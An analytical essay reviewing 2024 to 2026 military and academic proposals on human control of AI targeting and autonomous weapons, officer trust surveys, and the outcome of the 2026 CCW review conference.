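A commander might choose a low tolerance in a crowded city and a high one when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The controller would use "fuzzy logic", which lets a value count as, say, 80% high and 20% moderate, so that a small change in a score does not abruptly change the rules. Even the loosest setting keeps a human in the loop, which is more than Directive 3000.09 requires.

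The scheme depends heavily on the confidence score. Pfaff and colleagues note that an 80% chance of a tank does not show what the other 20% might be. They also propose training the software to recognize protected objects, so that it could warn of a 10% chance of a school bus. Deception is harder to handle. In one test, a small piece of tape on a stop sign made self-driving cars read it as a 60-mile-an-hour speed sign. Software that an enemy has fooled may still report high confidence, and the controller would then reduce supervision when the commander most needed it.

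### Explanations, automation bias and blame

A single accuracy figure can mislead a commander. Pfaff and colleagues imagine 90 tanks and 10 self-propelled guns. Software that labels all 100 as tanks is 90 percent accurate. Software that correctly identifies 80 tanks and all 10 guns is equally accurate, but only the second is useful to a commander who most wants to destroy the guns.

Pfaff and colleagues suggest that for life-and-death targeting, explainability is probably more important than accuracy. An explainable system might highlight which parts of an image led it to identify a tank and which lowered its confidence. Officers could then judge the risk and tighten control as conditions changed. This is sensible for a headquarters with time to study the image, but it offers much less to a C-RAM operator with seconds to act, and a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. They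 also found that explanations do not stop operators from concentrating on the output and missing its wider effects. The corps's software, for instance, could find a group of tanks but could not determine what the enemy meant to do with them.

Their main example of automation bias is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis defence system registered the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew trusted the system despite signs that the aircraft was civilian. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew for misreading accurate data under stress, so this is a doubtful example of people trusting a machine too much. A more relevant Korean study they cite found that institutional pressure and support from senior managers did more to build trust in a military decision system than the system's performance did.

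Pfaff and colleagues begin their discussion of responsibility with the Nuremberg trials, which held commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about. AI can cause unlawful harm even when everyone acts in good faith and the system works as designed. If this keeps happening and nobody is held responsible, people may stop applying the rules to human conduct too. But if the Army blamed commanders for every such harm, they might avoid systems that could save lives.

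Under the monograph's proposal, commanders would be accountable for their risk assessments and for keeping the system's data suited to where they use it. This partly answers Human Rights Watch's concern about accountability, because investigators would have a specific human decision to examine. It does little about a flaw hidden in a contractor's algorithm that the Army may not be able to inspect.

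Pfaff and colleagues judge such systems against a targeting process run by people alone. They reject a stricter test from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sparrow helped to found. That test would require operators to have full awareness of the target area and the means to abort an attack. Pfaff and colleagues reply that soldiers rarely have that awareness and cannot recall a bullet after firing it. But they also argue that fewer civilian deaths overall would not be enough if the software put one ethnic group, or hospitals and schools, at greater risk than before.

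Pfaff has since changed emphasis, arguing in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that the military should shift its attention from the model's reliability to how well people and machines think together.

### What officers and cadets say they trust

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024), who teaches at the War College, reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read a scenario about a hypothetical war involving a new AI technology, then rated their trust in working with it. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, including its use and the oversight it received. Overall, the officers questioned the merits of teaming with AI. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and whether regulators oversaw it.

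Lushenko and Sparrow then studied future officers in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). That May, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed the work on a War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, and questioned researchers' frequent assumption that cadets, who grew up with computers, will readily trust AI in war. Lushenko said cadets could be as much "digital immigrants" as natives. He also said they could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI used for strategic decisions.

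Senior officers, by contrast, had learned to support AI systems they did not trust, according to Lushenko, because military leaders kept describing the technology as essential to staying ahead of adversaries. This fits the Korean finding about institutional pressure, and it is a reason not to treat an army's adoption of AI as proof that its officers trust the technology.

Henschke distinguished between trusting a system and whether it deserves that trust. He described trust as an "unquestioning attitude", which is dangerous in a soldier who receives targets from software. Sparrow thought the solution was training and culture more than new ethical principles. Airlines have taught crews to consider that their instruments may be wrong, but soldiers can check a machine only if they regularly practise without it. Lushenko had tried something similar in class. One group of students planned without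 AI, a second used it to look for gaps, and a third relied on it from the start. The class concluded that people need their own experience to recognise bad output. This was a teaching exercise, and Lushenko gave no measurements.

Newer evidence suggests that military education can help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 West Point cadets and found them less prone to automation bias than the general public. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as a sign that the Army can teach appropriate scepticism. The result weakens Sparrow and Henschke's prediction that soldiers will come to treat a machine's advice as an order. However, cadets at an elite academy may not be typical of the Army, and the test did not take place in combat.

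## Proposed rules for using autonomous weapons, 2025 and 2026

Pfaff and colleagues wrote rules for software that finds targets but leaves the order to fire to a person. In January 2026 SSI published *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph about weapons that need no such order, by Brennan Deveraux, an Army major and strategist who works as a researcher at the Institute. Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon has detailed rules for building autonomous weapons but very few for using them. Around the same time, a philosopher, an Army lawyer and a colonel studying at the War College published their own views on what control over such weapons requires.

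### Why Deveraux wants a larger loop

Directive 3000.09 covers how officials should approve and test an autonomous weapon. Deveraux finds little in it for a commander who already has the weapon and must decide whether to launch it. Operators must use it "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, but he points out that this could apply to any weapon. He also counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in a short document. The criticism is mostly fair. The directive does require limits on time and area, but it leaves commanders to work out what those limits should be.

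Deveraux blames the gap on a fixation with the last moments of a strike. Drawing on Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who has advised his service on AI ethics, he argues that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. An autonomous weapon has no human in the loop if the loop begins when the weapon is activated, but always has one if the loop also covers the weapon's design, its mission and the decision about when and where to launch it. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to adopt this larger loop, which he says would rule out "the possibility of a weapon not being under human control".

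He then bases his test for appropriate human judgment on one from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Work wrote in 2021 that a commander meets the standard if the weapon's use follows directly from a person's considered choice to make a lawful attack. Horowitz's cases follow much the same logic. Deveraux also lists what the military should have in place before anyone makes that choice.

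### Certification, authority, restrictions and accountability

His framework has four "pillars", and he supports them with papers from the CCW talks.

**Certification.** One organisation would be in charge of doctrine and training for autonomous weapons. For the Army, Deveraux suggests its Fires Center of Excellence, which trains artillery soldiers, or its aviation counterpart. Operators would earn a formal qualification through classes and graded simulations, as joint fires observers do now. At the Group of Governmental Experts in 2018, some delegates said operators must know a weapon's characteristics and have reliable information about where they will use it. The American delegation said in 2021 that the relevant authorities should certify operators.

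**Authority.** Deveraux would count a lawful attack plan by a staff trained and certified on the weapon as enough human judgment to launch. He opposes reserving the decision for the secretary of war or a theatre commander, because this would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one. A division or joint task force could control weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. He declines to reopen the argument over "control" and "judgment" at the UN, where Russia said in 2024 that meaningful human control had "no general relation to law".

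The Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, and on wheeled military vehicles that are easily confused with civilian ones. It could also restrict use over dense cities. Deveraux would rather list forbidden targets than permitted ones, because allowing only distinctive targets, such as tracked vehicles, would make the weapons less useful. Staffs would complete a checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the time a weapon may operate without human contact. They would also have to justify using an autonomous weapon, for example by citing jammed communications. Deveraux took his model from a 2018 American working paper, in which the delegation compared a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex to artillery fire on the same ground. The Group's 2023 report also called for limits on targets and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

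In 2019 the Group agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Deveraux expects that an autonomous weapon will eventually hit something it should not. Under his proposal, investigators with technical expertise would then examine the whole mission, and the Pentagon could keep a database of mishaps like its aviation database. He does not think commanders should lose their jobs over every error. The American delegation had proposed similar reporting and investigation in 2021.

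Much of this is ordinary military practice applied to a new weapon, which makes it easier to adopt. The Pentagon could do so when it updates the directive, as ordered in June 2026. But Deveraux doubts that modern machine learning can always meet the directive's requirement for explainable systems, and suggests that policy may have to rely more on audits after the event. His framework therefore depends heavily on establishing afterward what the weapon did.

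### Precedents from hunting, protection and mines

Deveraux cites three older weapons to argue that the American military has long let machines do part of the killing without direct supervision. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army fired Sense and Destroy Armor artillery shells, each of which released two submunitions on parachutes. The submunitions scanned an area about 150 metres across for vehicles and fired down at them, destroying nearly 50. The Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s operated more independently. A ship fired it towards an enemy vessel beyond the horizon, and the missile searched a wide area by radar and chose its own target. In a later project, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, the Air Force and Army tried to build a weapon that would circle over land and hunt for vehicles.

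These cases support Deveraux less than he suggests. The shell searched a small patch of ground that soldiers had chosen, and he classes it as semi-autonomous. The Navy never fired the Tomahawk version at an enemy. The Pentagon tested the submunition successfully but never fielded it. Deveraux quotes Work's explanation that leaders feared unintended engagements as the search area or the mission grew. The United States was clearly interested in hunting weapons but was cautious about using them. Deveraux answers that better AI and cheap drones have since changed the balance of cost and benefit. That may be true of the cost, but a lower price does not make a weapon better at recognising its target.

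The precedent for protective weapons is stronger. Armies and navies have relied for decades on missile defences such as Patriot and Aegis, even after accidents including the downing of a British fighter jet in 2003. Deveraux accepts Sparrow and Henschke's point that operators can do little once these systems are active, and concludes that the important human decisions come earlier. He imagines a "bubble" of small drones that would protect a unit by flying into enemy drones. An operator would supervise the bubble from a tablet, but the commander could release the operator from this duty if the unit were about to be overrun.

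His third precedent is mines. The Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR lay on the seabed during the Cold War, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo when it detected one, ignoring surface ships. People decided where to lay it and what type of target it would attack, but not when it would fire. Deveraux proposes using loitering munitions in a similar way over land. Operators could limit such an aerial minefield to attacking armoured or tracked vehicles. Unlike with buried mines, they could also switch it off to let civilians through or move it elsewhere.

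### Convoys and unseen strikes

The larger loop has a problem that Deveraux does not address. If every weapon that somebody designed and launched is under human control, then a commander who sends a hunting drone into a crowded town has as much control as one who sends it into an empty desert, so "control" no longer separates good use from bad. Deveraux could reply that this is the purpose of the change, because he wants people to ask how well a commander prepared instead of whether a human was present. That is a reasonable question. But under his definition, the claim that humans are always in control offers no reassurance, and preventing bad use depends almost entirely on the restrictions.

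One of Deveraux's own examples suggests that restrictions are easily dropped when they protect the targets a commander most wants to hit. In it, loitering munitions watch a main supply route that the enemy must use for ammunition and fuel, and attack when they find three or more vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier. Deveraux had earlier suggested forbidding attacks on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, but supply trucks usually have wheels. An aid convoy or three families fleeing in their cars would also meet the three-vehicle test. He does not strictly contradict himself, because he offers the ban only as a possibility, and he adds that planners might limit the hours of the attack.

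Deveraux also concedes that in a coordinated attack with these weapons "many strikes would likely go unobserved", and that on the supply route a strike could happen without anyone knowing. Mishaps can be reported, investigated and entered in a database only if someone notices them. He proposes follow-up surveillance and digital systems to track every activated weapon. These would help, but he recommends autonomous weapons particularly for places with poor communications and strong enemy air defences, where surveillance is hardest. A munition that destroys itself on impact also destroys its records unless it has already transmitted them.

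### Can limits set before launch count as control?

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, gives a more careful defence of control exercised in advance. Wood (2026) distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that the policy loop alone can provide meaningful human control.

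Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. Wood compares a commander whose weapon still hits a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not all of its effects, and is responsible for having taken the risk.

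Wood's conditions make this more than a redefinition. Users must understand the weapon well enough to predict roughly what it will do, and know how to narrow the possible outcomes. He assumes that they act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. Under his definition, a commander who launches a weapon without understanding it lacks meaningful control, even though Deveraux would still consider that commander in the loop. An investigator of the supply-route attack could also use Wood's version to ask specifically whether the commander knew who else used that road and at what hours, and set the limits accordingly.

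This answers much of the worry about responsibility, but it does not solve the problem of unseen strikes. A commander may be fully responsible for a strike that burns a convoy of cars, but if nobody reports it, the commander would not learn that the target criteria were wrong before using them again.

Wood also argues that software which only recommends targets can undermine human control more than an autonomous weapon does. He calls such software "will-offloading" because people who defer to its recommendations hand over their own judgment. An autonomous weapon can be "will-extending" because its user has to think through the whole engagement before launch. This contrast is useful and fits the evidence on automation bias, but it holds only if people do the planning. If a staff lets software propose the search area and the target list, and approves them without much thought, no person has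 really made the decision that the weapon carries out.

### An Army lawyer's case for meaningful human control

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law journal article, starts from the same remark by Chapa as Deveraux does and reaches the opposite conclusion. Since people can draw the loop wherever they like, Major Jason DiNapoli, an Army judge advocate, would stop using it to evaluate military AI. He compares the problem to adaptive cruise control. A driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and setting the speed, but only on the loop if the process covers just the distance to the car in front. He finds the same ambiguity in the Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, which would take general directions from a pilot in another aircraft and might break off to deal with a sudden threat.

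DiNapoli also objects that the concept of a human in the loop sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. The concept encourages officials to add a human to a process without asking what that person can contribute, and it draws attention away from the people who shaped the system earlier. Deveraux's larger loop takes earlier decisions into account, but it makes the lack of a minimum a bigger problem because it counts everyone involved, whatever they contribute.

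DiNapoli proposes that the Pentagon adopt meaningful human control as its guide for choosing and attacking targets. People could establish that control in various ways at different stages of a system's development and use. He thinks the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed form. His proposal is striking for an Army lawyer because American diplomats have resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" for years.

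### Lessons from submarines, landmines and drone strikes

*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) is the most cautious of the military papers. Colonel R. Ryan Bell completed it in December 2025 as a research project while he was a War College fellow at Duke University, and it is not an SSI publication. Unlike Deveraux, who looks to history for support for using autonomous weapons, Bell looks to it for warnings.

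Before the First World War, naval custom required a warship to stop a merchant ship and ensure the crew's safety before sinking it. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, and in February 1915 Germany began sinking Allied merchant ships around Britain without warning. More than 1,100 civilians died on the *Lusitania* that May. Countries signed treaties between the wars to try to restore the old rules, but the United States, which had supported them, waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan in the Second World War. Bell concludes that countries abandon vague rules under pressure. The same could happen to Deveraux's restrictions, which commanders would be most tempted to loosen when losing. Deveraux himself says troops in danger of being overrun need less certainty about a target.

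Bell and Deveraux both write about mines but draw different lessons. Deveraux's main example is a naval mine that could distinguish submarines from surface ships. Bell's is the anti-personnel landmine, which cannot distinguish a soldier from a child and may go on killing for years after a war. Deveraux's aerial minefield would avoid the problem of killing after a war, since operators could shut it down. Whether it could distinguish soldiers from civilians depends on its target criteria, and "three or more vehicles" is a poor criterion for doing so.

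The third case concerns "signature strikes", in which American drone crews attacked people whose behaviour resembled that of militants, without knowing who they were. Secrecy about the criteria made it hard to hold anyone accountable for mistakes. The Obama administration introduced a standard of "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed, and the Trump administration later relaxed some of the restrictions. Because people piloted the aircraft remotely, the strikes reveal little about machines choosing targets, but they are good evidence of what can go wrong when a pattern is used in place of an identified target, as it is on Deveraux's supply route.

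Bell wants the Pentagon to define meaningful human control in its policy. Under his definition, commanders would have to understand the situation and the system's reasoning, be able to intervene in time, and remain accountable for the result. Controls would tighten as autonomy increased, with a strong presumption against weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. He would regulate these weapons rather than ban them. He rejects the argument that limits would put the United States at a disadvantage, on the grounds that unrestrained systems may be unpredictable and easy to fool.

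Bell says that a weapon should generally not fire when communications fail, but he allows limited autonomous attacks if commanders have approved the contingency beforehand and set strict limits of time and area. Nobody can intervene in such an attack, so it does not meet his own definition of control. Bell therefore relies on limits set in advance, as Deveraux and Wood do, in the situation where armies most want autonomous weapons. He differs from them mainly in treating this as a narrow exception and in asking for a record of every engagement for investigators to audit.

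### The 2026 review conference and the campaign for a treaty

Deveraux expected no binding international limits, noting that the UN talks had produced consensus only on basic guidelines. Events in 2026 have so far supported his prediction. The Group of Governmental Experts had made some progress on wording. Wood reports that its 2025 draft replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the two rival terms. The draft also called for weapons whose effects are predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using them.

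The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 after a week of negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting them, but their proposal failed.

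Participants disagreed about how much this achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The campaigners' description seems more accurate, because states can fulfil the mandate with a non-binding document, and any one of the 128 parties can still block it. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a ban.

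Nearly 100 countries nevertheless spoke in favour of negotiating a treaty to ban weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. Such a ban would outlaw most of the missions that Deveraux describes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding rules. In August it published a working paper on what those rules should include (ICRC, 2026), and during the conference it warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

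The ban on landmines is one precedent for getting around the consensus rule. When the CCW's restrictions on mines proved too weak, governments and campaigners agreed on a ban in a separate treaty, which Bell says 164 nations have adopted since 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could be stricter than anything the CCW is likely to produce, but it would probably not bind the countries building most of these weapons.
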